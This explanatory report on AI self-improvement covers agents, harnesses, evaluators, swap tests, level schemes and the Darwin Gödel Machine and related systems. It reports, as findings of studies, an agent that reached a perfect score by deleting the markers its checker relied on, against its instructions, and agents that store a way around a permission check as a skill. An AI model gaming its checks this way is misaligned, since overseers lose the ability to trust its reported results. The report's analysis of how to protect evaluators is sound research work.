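# Weak and Strong AI Self-Improvement, and the Observability Needed to Find Failures

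## How an AI system can change itself

AI self-improvement is the process by which an AI system helps produce a better version of itself or its own work. In the loosest sense, a chatbot improves itself when it rereads its draft and corrects a mistake. Other systems rewrite parts of their own software, and some run experiments on how to train AI models. Research on the subject has grown quickly. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers posted since 2024 and found that 74% dated from 2026, though their searches favoured recent work. They also found that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) covers projects with very different ambitions. The differences are easier to see once the parts of such a system are described, since a given improvement may change only one of them.

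### Models, agents and harnesses

A present-day AI system is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly giving the model examples or tasks, scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the scores. After training, the weights normally stay the same, however many people use the model.

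A model called once gives one answer and stops. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads the state of a task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result and chooses again until it reaches a stopping condition. The software around the model is called the harness. It contains the instructions the model reads before each task, the tools the model can use, a memory of earlier work and the control code that connects them. Because the harness is mostly ordinary text and code, people can read and edit it, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agent can too.

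An evaluator is whatever determines whether a result, or a change to the system, is good enough to keep. It can be a set of automatic tests, a second model acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because calling a system "better" means nothing until something measures it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or versions. SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark for coding agents, consists of problems that users reported in popular Python projects. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. The second condition catches regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it.

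A score doesn't explain why an agent succeeded or failed, so engineers read the trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did during a task, including its tool calls, intermediate results and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* contrasts this with black-box evaluation, which offers less help in understanding the agent's result. But a trace can mislead. In an example from Anthropic, a travel agent program's trace ends with a statement that it has booked a flight, but someone has to check the airline's database to learn whether the reservation exists.

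### One round of the loop

A firm might use a coding agent to write programs for handling invoices. One program must read due dates from suppliers' files and send payment reminders. A British supplier's file contains the date 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. The program reads it in the American format, as 4 March, and sends a reminder thirty days early.

A round of self-improvement begins with the agent carrying out a batch of tasks while the harness records traces. Then a person or program has to find a failure. In the invoice example, a customer complains, and an engineer or a second model follows the trace back to the point where the agent assumed the American date order. The next step is to propose a change, such as adding a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to establish which country a file comes from before reading its dates. The evaluator tests the proposal by running the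 altered agent on the invoice task again, and on older tasks in case the new sentence harms its performance there. One success is weak evidence, because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). If the results hold up, the firm keeps the change; otherwise it discards it. The next round starts from whichever version the firm kept.

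The part of the system that proposes, tests and selects changes is the improver. It may be a program, a model, or a laboratory full of people and agents. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a round as

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\ \Phi_k)$$

where $X_k$ is the thing under revision in round $k$, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback on it (the complaint, the trace, the test results) and $I_k$ is the improver. The improver carries an index of its own because it, too, can differ from one round to the next. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, break the same round into three operations: generating candidate changes, selecting one, and committing it to the system. Their formula deliberately leaves open whether the committed change makes the system more capable or safer. A careless evaluator will commit a harmful change as readily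 as a useful one.

Developers can already assemble such a loop from published parts. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) sets one up around an agent that examines a fictional company on behalf of a possible buyer. The company's files contain deliberate contradictions. For example, the board presentation puts annual recurring revenue at $43.0 million, while the finance department's figures put it at $36.9 million. The agent works through five traced runs. Comments on those runs, some written in the role of a human reviewer and some by a model, become automatic tests that a developer can rerun. An optimisation program then uses the traces, comments and test results to rank possible changes to the harness, and passes the list to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to implement. A developer can approve each change before it takes effect or connect the loop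 to a process that installs changes automatically.

### What a round leaves behind

Two rounds can look alike from outside but have very different lasting effects. Gong and colleagues distinguish local improvement, which ends with the task; persistent adaptation, which carries over into later tasks; and recursive development, which changes the procedures that produce or accept later changes. The agent with the date problem can go through all three.

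Suppose first that a test catches the mistake while the agent is still working. The agent reads the error message, rewrites the program and passes the test. The program is now correct, but the agent itself hasn't changed and will make the same mistake with the next British invoice. Chen and colleagues put such corrections at the short-lived end of their scale because the system doesn't keep a refined output after the episode ends. Even this correction depends on the error message. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and others, which found that language models reconsidering their reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail to correct it and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

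Adding the new sentence to the instructions would be a lasting change to the system, as would a date-reading tool that won't run until the agent names a country. Either repair would persist after the task ends, but so would a bad one. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns high scores with it and applies it in later work, and a model trained on records of that work may also learn to do it.

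Neither repair changes the improver. Suppose the firm now asks why the date fault lasted so long, and finds that its improver looks only at tasks customers complain about and tests each fix only on the file that caused the complaint. The firm changes the procedure so that after every confirmed failure, the improver writes a dozen variants of the task using other countries' conventions, and a fix must pass them all. The agent handles dates no better than it did with the new sentence. If it misreads a German price next month because Germans write a comma where Americans write a decimal point, though, the improver may catch the fault in one round instead of four. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes a test for recursive self-improvement that fits this case. The test is whether a change that the system retains alters how it produces the next improvement. An altered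 improver can also be worse, and only later rounds can show whether this one is. The dozen variants take time and money, and they might lead the firm to reject good fixes over cases that never arise in practice.

### What can change, and how long it lasts

Almost any part of an AI system can be the thing under revision. The table follows the date problem through the main candidates.

| What changes | In the date example | What reaches the next round |
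|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A sentence about date formats | The sentence, until someone edits or deletes it |
| Tools | A date reader that requires a country | The tool, for any task that calls it |
| Memory | A note about the British supplier | The note, which helps only when the agent retrieves it |
| Training data | A collection of corrected invoice programs | The examples, which do nothing until a training run uses them |
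| Weights | Further training on those examples | The new habit, in this model and often in models that developers train from it |
| Training code | A scoring rule that penalises guessed formats | The rule, which affects every model the code trains from then on |
| Research process | A new way of choosing which failures to study | The way of working, in every project that follows it |

Instructions, tools and memory are part of the harness. Edits to the harness accumulate indefinitely and can stay in place when the firm replaces the model, although text written for the old model may not suit the new one. Changes to weights normally last as long as the model does. Test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights while handling a user's request, is an exception. Chen and colleagues describe those updates as lasting for a session.

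Research systems vary a lot in how many of the parts in the table they can change. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) classifies memory as the narrowest layer. Its own system, Recuris, rewrites only the part that manages memory and keeps the model and the improvement procedure fixed. *Dalek* (2026) outlines how researchers have gradually moved from revising single instructions to revising workflows, then harness code, and finally the code that does the optimising. For robots, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) also includes the robot's body and the tool it holds.

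Training code and research methods, in the lower rows of the table, are often used to make a different system, so a change to them is not always a change to the system that made it. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, let an AI agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. The same changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. In this set-up, which Karpathy called autoresearch, the agent could modify one file and was evaluated on one measurable target, with a fixed time limit for each experiment. The agent itself did not change because, as Kahn notes, it was tuning a separate model that was much smaller and less sophisticated. An edit to training code counts as a change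 to the improver only if the code helps form or accept the system's own later updates.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The idea that self-improvement might build on itself predates any system able to attempt it. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes this passage, including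 the condition.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was interested in how a much weaker system might reach that level. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) used "seed AI" to mean an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He thought a seed AI would yield benefits only once it had some intelligence to apply to its own design. In the early stages, he expected human programmers to do nearly all the work, while the AI improved small parts of itself against simple, clear-cut measures supplied by the programmers. Karpathy's setup, with one file and one target, looks much like that early stage, except that the AI was improving part of another system. Today's language models also weren't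 designed for self-understanding. An agent can read its harness as a programmer would, but its weights are numbers with no explanatory comments.

Current evidence falls well short of the intelligence explosion Good described. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that no study has shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Repeating a loop many times does not make the improvement recursive. A firm could run the invoice loop for years and collect a thousand good repairs without the improver itself getting any better.

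The loop can act only on a fault that a person or an evaluator has found. A customer's complaint revealed the date fault. A due date of 25/04/2026 would have stopped the program with an error, since there is no twenty-fifth month. But 03/04/2026 is a valid date whether the day or the month comes first, so it raised no error, and a test suite containing only American invoices would never have caught the fault. Observability, which is how much of a system's condition engineers can work out from what it records, therefore limits what any improver can repair.

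## Where weak self-improvement ends and strong begins

The pair $(S, I)$ represents a self-improving system, where $S$ is the solver and $I$ is the improver. The solver is everything that takes part in doing the tasks. In the invoice agent, the solver is the model, its instructions, its date-reading tool and its notes on suppliers.

In weak self-improvement, $S$ changes from round to round while $I$ stays the same. In strong self-improvement, the system also replaces $I$ with an improver $I'$ that gets more out of the same starting point:

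$$g(S, I', B) > g(S, I, B)$$

Here $g(S, I, B)$ is the average gain in the solver's performance when improver $I$ starts from solver $S$ and uses budget $B$, which covers computing time, model calls and human help. Both sides of the inequality use the same solver and budget, so only the improver can account for the difference. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls the experiment that checks this inequality a swap test. The test runs the earlier and later improvers on identical copies of a system, with equal budgets, and compares the successors. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also counts a successor as better at improving if it makes a comparable further improvement with less work than the version that produced it.

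A change to the improver may not make it better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot learning to grasp. If the robot notices that its training lacks cases of objects slipping, revises how it gathers practice and keeps using the revised method, it has changed its improver, whether or not it then learns faster. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a simulated robot agent adopted one revision of its own improvement method, but repeated runs did not show whether the revision was any better.

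The runaway process that Good described requires more than one better improver, because $I'$ must produce a still better $I''$, and so on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats this as a separate claim with its own test. Researchers make two successors to the updated improver, one using the knowledge it has acquired and one with that knowledge frozen. The successor that uses the knowledge must beat both the other successor and the updated improver.

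What counts as "self" in self-improvement depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a firm buys a better improver from a supplier, the inequality holds, but the system hasn't improved itself. If the system is the whole firm, including its engineers, then a better testing procedure that they devise does count. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in this structural sense, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. In many agents, the solver $S$ and the improver $I$ also share one language model, which both does the tasks and proposes the changes, so a new model alters both. To compare the old and new models fairly as improvers, one has to give each the same frozen copy of the solver, with the old model still in it, to work on.

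### Ten rounds each

The figures in this example are invented. The firm sets aside 1,000 invoices that no improver sees, and its agent handles 40% of them correctly. The old improver tests each fix only on the file that caused the complaint, while the new one also tests it on a dozen variants of that file. Each improver gets ten rounds with its own copy of the agent, the same practice invoices and the same computing limit. Afterwards, the old improver's copy handles 52% of the hidden invoices correctly and the new improver's copy handles 60%. Starting from this agent, the new improver gains 20 percentage points in ten rounds, 8 more than the old one.

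The firm might have drawn the opposite conclusion from its own history. There, the old improver worked first and raised the agent from 40% to 52%. The firm then switched to the new improver, and ten more rounds brought the agent to 58%. The gain fell from 12 points to 6, as though the improver had got worse. In fact the easy faults were gone, as the full set of four experiments would reveal:

| Ten rounds by | Starting from 40% | Starting from 52% |
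|---|---|---|
| Old improver | +12 points | +3 points |
| New improver | +20 points | +6 points |

The history contains only two of the four results, the old improver's 40% and the new one's 52%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this the diagonal problem. They prove that if the solver's state fully determines which improver works on it, more runs of the same loop can't show whether the improver made a difference, because the same records could arise even if it made none. The error can also run the other way. In their example, two solvers both score zero, and any improver will raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. A researcher who sees only the old improver on the first solver and the new one on the second will credit the new one with an advantage of 0.7 that doesn't exist. The two improvers therefore need to start from identical copies of the same solver, not just from solvers with equal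 scores.

Equal numbers of rounds don't always use equal resources. If writing and running the variants doubles the resources each of the new improver's rounds uses, the old improver should get twenty rounds to the new one's ten. On the invented figures, the old improver would gain 12 points in the first ten rounds and 3 in the next ten, reducing the new improver's lead from 8 points to 5. The starting point also matters. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, compared a fixed program for choosing which questions to ask a teacher with one that revised itself, and gave both the same number of questions. They performed identically until the mix of tasks changed. After that, the self-revising program had on average determined the answers to 50% of inputs during learning, against 9% for the fixed one. A simple rule that picked the best available question did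 better than both and used fewer resources.

The hidden invoices guard against mistaking luck for improvement, an error that grows with repetition. An improver that keeps whichever version scores highest will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and the scores contain independent random errors, it will accept 4.2 of the changes on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the final score exceeds the first by about 2.5 times their standard deviation, though the system is no better. Fresh test tasks remove this false gain, but scores still vary by chance between runs, and small advantages take a lot of testing to confirm. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000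 games between the old and new versions.

Researchers rarely run the full comparison. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies, up to October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claim a better improver and 23 of those report a related experiment, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starts at matched budgets. In one of the four, on a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Another seven studies compare a run in which the improver may change with one in which it stays frozen. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change improves results over the whole run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the later improver, because the two runs soon have different solvers to work on.

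### A second sense of "weak"

"Weak" can also describe the faults that a system deals with. In this sense, a weak system repairs faults that someone has already found, and a stronger one finds faults for itself. The two senses often coincide, since a typical fixed improver works through a list of complaints. But a fixed improver can also look for new faults, and an improver that modifies itself may only repair known ones.

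Programs that test software with random inputs are one case. Suppose the firm writes a program that picks a random date, prints it on an invoice in the style of a randomly chosen country, and checks that the agent reads back the same date. One night it finds that the agent misreads invoices from Thailand, where the calendar runs 543 years ahead and 2026 is 2569. No customer had complained about this and no engineer had thought of it. The program can go on finding new faults for years, and the agent improves as the firm repairs them, but the program's own code stays the same. Because it checks only dates, it can't detect that the agent has confused Australian with American dollars.

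The opposite case is an improver that gets better at repairing a fixed list of faults. After fifty date repairs, it might learn to check the tool that reads the file first, cutting the rounds it needs per fault from four to two. If that advantage holds in a same-start comparison, the system has improved its improver. But it still learns of faults only when customers complain, so the Thai invoices keep failing until someone reports them. A large gain on a known list is no evidence that an improver can find faults missing from the list. To keep the two questions separate, this report uses "weak" and "strong" for improvers and "known" and "unlisted" for faults.

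### What the published schemes rank

Several writers have arranged self-improvement into levels, some by what changes, some by who drives the change, and others by the effect. These are different scales, although they look interchangeable because nearly all of them end with a system that improves its own ability to improve.

The terms "weak" and "strong" come from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises Yampolskiy's three levels. Level 1 is self-modification, in which a program alters its own code without necessarily getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. Level 2, weak recursive self-improvement, raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and runs into diminishing returns.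 Level 3, the strong form, improves the underlying capability to improve. The levels differ mainly in what the changes achieve. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all of today's language models and agents at Level 2, including agents that can rewrite the code that runs them, and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached Level 3. The four matched comparisons that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found don't contradict this, since they come from research experiments and each covers a limited set of tasks.

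Improvement that is "weak" in Yampolskiy's scheme can still be large. Turchin argues that improvement without recursion could produce a mild form of superintelligence, because the gains from different kinds of change may multiply even if each kind has diminishing returns. This theoretical model is untested, but it suggests that weak improvement may not be harmless. Turchin's own levels rank the part that changes, from hardware at the bottom through learning and code to the system's goals at the top. The paper also covers acquiring more resources, running more copies and organisations that include people. A change at a low level can still strengthen the improver. Faster hardware, for example, lets it test more candidates in a day, although a comparison at equal computing budgets would remove that advantage. Turchin also uses "recursive" loosely, for any series of self-improvements in which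 earlier results help with later ones, and calls a rise in the ability to improve "meta-improving".

The most discussed scheme of 2026 is the five-level roadmap in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, by Duan and colleagues. It ranks AI systems by how much of the improvement process they control. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), a system at Level 1 carries out upgrades that people designed, and at Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and chooses the remedies. At Levels 3 and 4 it also chooses what to learn next and how to adapt once in use. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself. Duan and colleagues classified 491 papers this way and placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Even at Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release.

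A system could have the controls of Level 5 and use them badly, so the roadmap splits the level in two. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calls recursion structural when a revision that the system inherits controls a later round of improvement, and effective when the revision also leads to better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. Effective Level 5 comes close to the inequality above, whereas structural Level 5 requires only that $I$ has changed and that the change is in use. So a paper's place among the 5.9% doesn't imply that its improver got better. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), on skills for robots, makes more cautious claims than many papers. It places its own loop at the first three levels and calls a gain self-improvement only when it can be measured against a control version.

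Online forums have produced simpler divisions. A LessWrong post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls self-improvement "easy" when AI researchers replace human ones and build better AI systems, and "hard" when a system turns itself into a more efficient version with the same memories and goals. By that standard, GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy, and GPT-5 changing its own architecture without losing anything it had learned would be hard. One commenter objected that creating a new version of oneself sounds the same as creating a successor. The reply was that a new architecture would hold everything the old one knew. But this continuity has no bearing on the strength of the improver, because a new system could be far better at research with none of the old one's memories, or no better with all of them. Another forum scheme separates improvement to the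 software around a model, to the research that produces models, and to a model's own internals. It also ranks what changes.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) uses a ladder of levels. At the lowest level, the system makes no lasting changes by itself. At the highest, an independent evaluator has verified that the system has become better at improving. The ladder is unusual in making outside proof a separate level.

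| Scheme | What the levels mainly rank | Requires proof that the improver got better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, three levels | Effect: none needed, on tasks, on improving | In principle, at Level 3 |
| Turchin, hardware to goals | What changes | No |
| Duan and colleagues, five levels | Who controls the process | Only for effective Level 5 |
| "Easy" and "hard" | Building a successor or transforming oneself | No |
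| Surrounding software, research, model internals | What changes | No |
| *Who Improves the Robot?*, six levels | What lasts, then effect | Yes, at the top level |

The same change can get very different labels under different classifications, so a claim that a system has reached "Level 3" or "Level 5" means little unless it names the classification. Suppose the firm's engineers design the dozen-variants procedure, a coding agent installs it, and it passes the same-start comparison. For Yampolskiy this would be Level 3, provided that the engineers count as part of the system. For Turchin it is a change of code. On Duan and colleagues' ladder it is Level 1, because the AI system only carried out what people had designed.

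### Hard cases

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers can become faster by compiling themselves, but the programmer is the improver. Suppose a programmer adds a technique for producing faster programs to a compiler's source code. The old compiler translates the new source code into a compiler that produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. That compiler then compiles its own source code, and the result is a compiler that also runs fast. Compiling a third time normally yields the same program, so the gains stop. The compiler applied the technique but did not propose or select it. If the system includes the programmer, a faster compiler may strengthen the improver a little by allowing more experiments per day, but the improvements still depend on the programmer's ideas.

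Giving a model longer to think about a task can raise its chance of a correct answer, but nothing carries over to the next task, as with the agent's mid-task correction of the invoice program. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) puts such adaptation within a task on its lowest level of improvement, below systems that keep changes for later tasks. For Liu and colleagues, a corrected piece of work, even if saved, is not an improvement to the agent unless the correction also alters something the agent reuses, such as its weights or harness. Longer thinking is therefore neither weak nor strong self-improvement in the lasting sense. It can look like strong self-improvement if the improver is the part that thinks for longer. The improver's proposals may well get better, but only because of the extra thinking, and the equal-budget condition is meant to catch this, since an old improver given the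 same time might do equally well.

In automated architecture search, a program generates designs for neural networks, trains each for a while and keeps the best. Zhang and colleagues give it as their example of Level 2, since the search procedure stays fixed however good the networks become. Often it isn't even self-improvement, because the networks it designs play no part in the search. The case is harder to classify when the search program also trains a predictor of which designs will do well and refits it after every batch. The predictor is part of the improver, and it gets more accurate. *Who Improves the Robot?* would not count this as a change to the improver, because it treats refitting a component by a fixed procedure as part of running the existing mechanism. A same-start comparison might count it as a change, because a search with the trained predictor could well find good designs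 sooner than one with an untrained predictor.

Whether this is weak or strong self-improvement depends on what the predictor has learned. If it mostly remembers designs it has already seen scored, the later search starts with some of the answers. Similarly, Chen, Zhu and Zheng disqualified one published comparison because the system's inherited research notes carried parts of solutions into the new tasks. If the predictor also speeds up the search for kinds of network it has never seen, it has in effect made the improver better, even though the rule for training the predictor hasn't changed. Testing old and new predictors on an unfamiliar family of designs would distinguish these cases.

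An agent that improves only its own logging does no task any better. Suppose the invoice agent starts to record which country it assumed for each file. It still misreads British dates. *Who Improves the Robot?* sorts parts by whether the system uses them to do the task or only to improve, so the new log belongs to the improver. Unlike an ordinary repair, this change alters the improver and leaves the solver's performance the same. If the improver reads the log and traces the date fault in one round instead of four, the system has taken a small step of strong self-improvement before its score has moved. If neither the improver nor an engineer ever reads the log, nothing has improved. A benchmark run on the day of the change would give the same result in both cases.

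The last case is a company whose AI writes most of its code. Der Spiegel (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of more than 80%, and interviews a researcher named Yang who doesn't regard this as genuine recursive self-improvement. Yang argues that people still decide which parts of the code the AI should work on and must check the results line by line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a similar threshold, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the company says it hasn't reached that point. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, likewise describes an AI system that creates a better one, which in turn creates a better one.

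These definitions make autonomy the test. But if the improver is the whole company, including both people and agents, it can get better while people stay heavily involved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models research and development this way, as a system whose loop can be largely closed with many people still in it, so long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. On this view, self-improvement can be strong even with human involvement. A high share of AI-written code isn't enough to establish strong self-improvement, because the code may be routine work that wasn't holding the research back, or checking it may take up the time saved by having AI write it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that more participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each cycle adds to the capacity for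 the next.

In principle, the same-start comparison also applies to a company. Two equally skilled teams would start with the same model, computing budget and number of months, but one would use last year's agents and the other this year's. If the second team's successor is reliably better, this year's agents have made the company a stronger improver. In practice, a company has only one history, and its staff, computing power and agents all change together, so the agents' effect is hard to isolate.

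## Repairing faults that are already known

A system can repair known faults without its improver getting any better. It needs a reproducible failure, a test of whether the repair worked, permission to edit the faulty part and a way to undo a bad edit. Software projects routinely provide all four. An agent's harness is also software, so a coding agent can repair its own harness in the same way.

### From bug report to accepted change

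Django, a set of tools for building websites in Python, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. One person could register as "maria" and another as "maria" plus a line break, and the two names would look the same on most pages. Fixing this fault is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows the fault and its fix.

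An agent repairing this fault would first give Django the second version of "maria" and confirm that Django accepts it. Django does so because the pattern that defines a legal name ends with a dollar sign, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the point just before a final line break. The agent would replace the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. Django has one pattern for unaccented English letters and another for all alphabets, and both need the edit. If the agent changed only the first, Django would still accept "José" plus a line break.

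The benchmark then runs tests to check whether the edit fixes the bug and whether it breaks anything that worked before. The agent never sees these tests and works only from the bug report and the code. If the edit fails, the agent or an engineer can restore the old pattern from version control, which stores earlier states of the code.

Repairing Django doesn't itself change the agent, but the agent might save a note to check how patterns treat line breaks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) would count that as self-improvement only if the agent reused the note and did better work as a result. An engineer can delete a bad note in seconds, but a change to the agent's weights can affect many more decisions and is harder to trace or reverse.

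Reproducing the failure is especially important when it is intermittent. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, ten clean runs after an edit are weak evidence that the edit fixed it, since they would happen 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) even if the edit did nothing.

### Agents that repair their own code

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) had an agent repair its own harness in this way. In each round, the current agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the system stores its scores in an archive. The best agent so far then studies the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code, which produces the next agent. The weights of the underlying models never change. A separate model call, the overseer, checks the running agent about every 30 seconds and can cancel a run that is stuck or has strayed from its task.

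"Best" here means the highest utility, which for each task is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

where $p$ is the score from 0 to 1, $c$ the cost in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. A task that hits the five-minute limit earns half the usual amount. By this formula, a correct answer that costs $10 and takes almost five minutes is worth about 0.5, and so is a wrong answer that is instant and free. An agent can therefore raise its utility by working faster, without solving anything new.

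Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in round 14, then ended at 51%. The first version could change a file only by rewriting all of it. Later versions could edit a few lines at a time, and the agent gained a tool in the ninth round for finding where a piece of code is defined. The score fell from 38% to 30% between rounds 4 and 5, and from 44% to 27% between rounds 12 and 13. Chance can move a score on 50 tasks by several points, so not every dip was a regression. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster and cheaper work, because the five-minute limit had probably held down the first agent's scores.

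The Darwin Gödel Machine is a similar system with a different way of choosing which agent to modify. It takes its name from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and rely on benchmark tests instead. Their system keeps every agent that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents, and any of them can become the parent of a new agent unless its score is already perfect. The chance of selection is proportional to

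$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to build on the weaker but unexplored agent.

Once the system has picked a parent, a separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code. One request led to a tool that replaces a passage of a file only if the exact passage occurs once. If the passage is missing or occurs several times, the tool reports an error. The change came with tests for each of these cases, and the agent that gained the tool became the ancestor of many later ones. Other edits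 were so damaging that only 51% of the agents produced in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest.

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The researchers also ran restricted versions of the system and repeated the experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages.

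| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is a comparison with a frozen improver, where the original agent makes every edit. It suggests that letting the improver change helped, but the budgets weren't equal, since the frozen run on SWE-bench cost only about $10,000. The Polyglot scores on 50 tasks also overstate the best agent's performance. It scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). Such a drop is expected if the search favoured an agent that was lucky on the 50 tasks or had adapted to them.

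Much of the improvement was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although the run had not used that benchmark. When the researchers replaced the underlying model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the improved one scored 59.5%. But the loop had started from a deliberately simple agent, and its best agent performed about as well as the best hand-built open-source agent, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the model used in the original run.

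Both systems' scores are now far behind the best result on SWE-bench Verified, which had reached 80.9% by February 2026. OpenAI had by then stopped reporting the benchmark because of faulty tests and because models had seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the username task when given only the task's ID number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Memorised answers can't easily explain the gains from harness repair, though, because the underlying models stayed the same throughout. A later self-improving system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while it is still working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

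### A perfect score from a weakened check

An archive of earlier versions does not protect against a bad edit that scores well. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to work on another known failure. The model sometimes wrote results for software tests it had never run when its input grew very long. To detect this, the harness put special markers in its records of real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a checking program flagged the text as imitated tool use.

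One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine changes. Its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but the underlying fault remained. It had removed the markers from the records, against its instructions, so the checking program had nothing to detect.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible. But the markers were still in code that the agents could edit, and in this run, choosing by score alone would have selected the agent that cheated. An improver therefore must not be able to edit anything the evaluator relies on, including the records it reads.

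### Repair and optimisation at Anthropic

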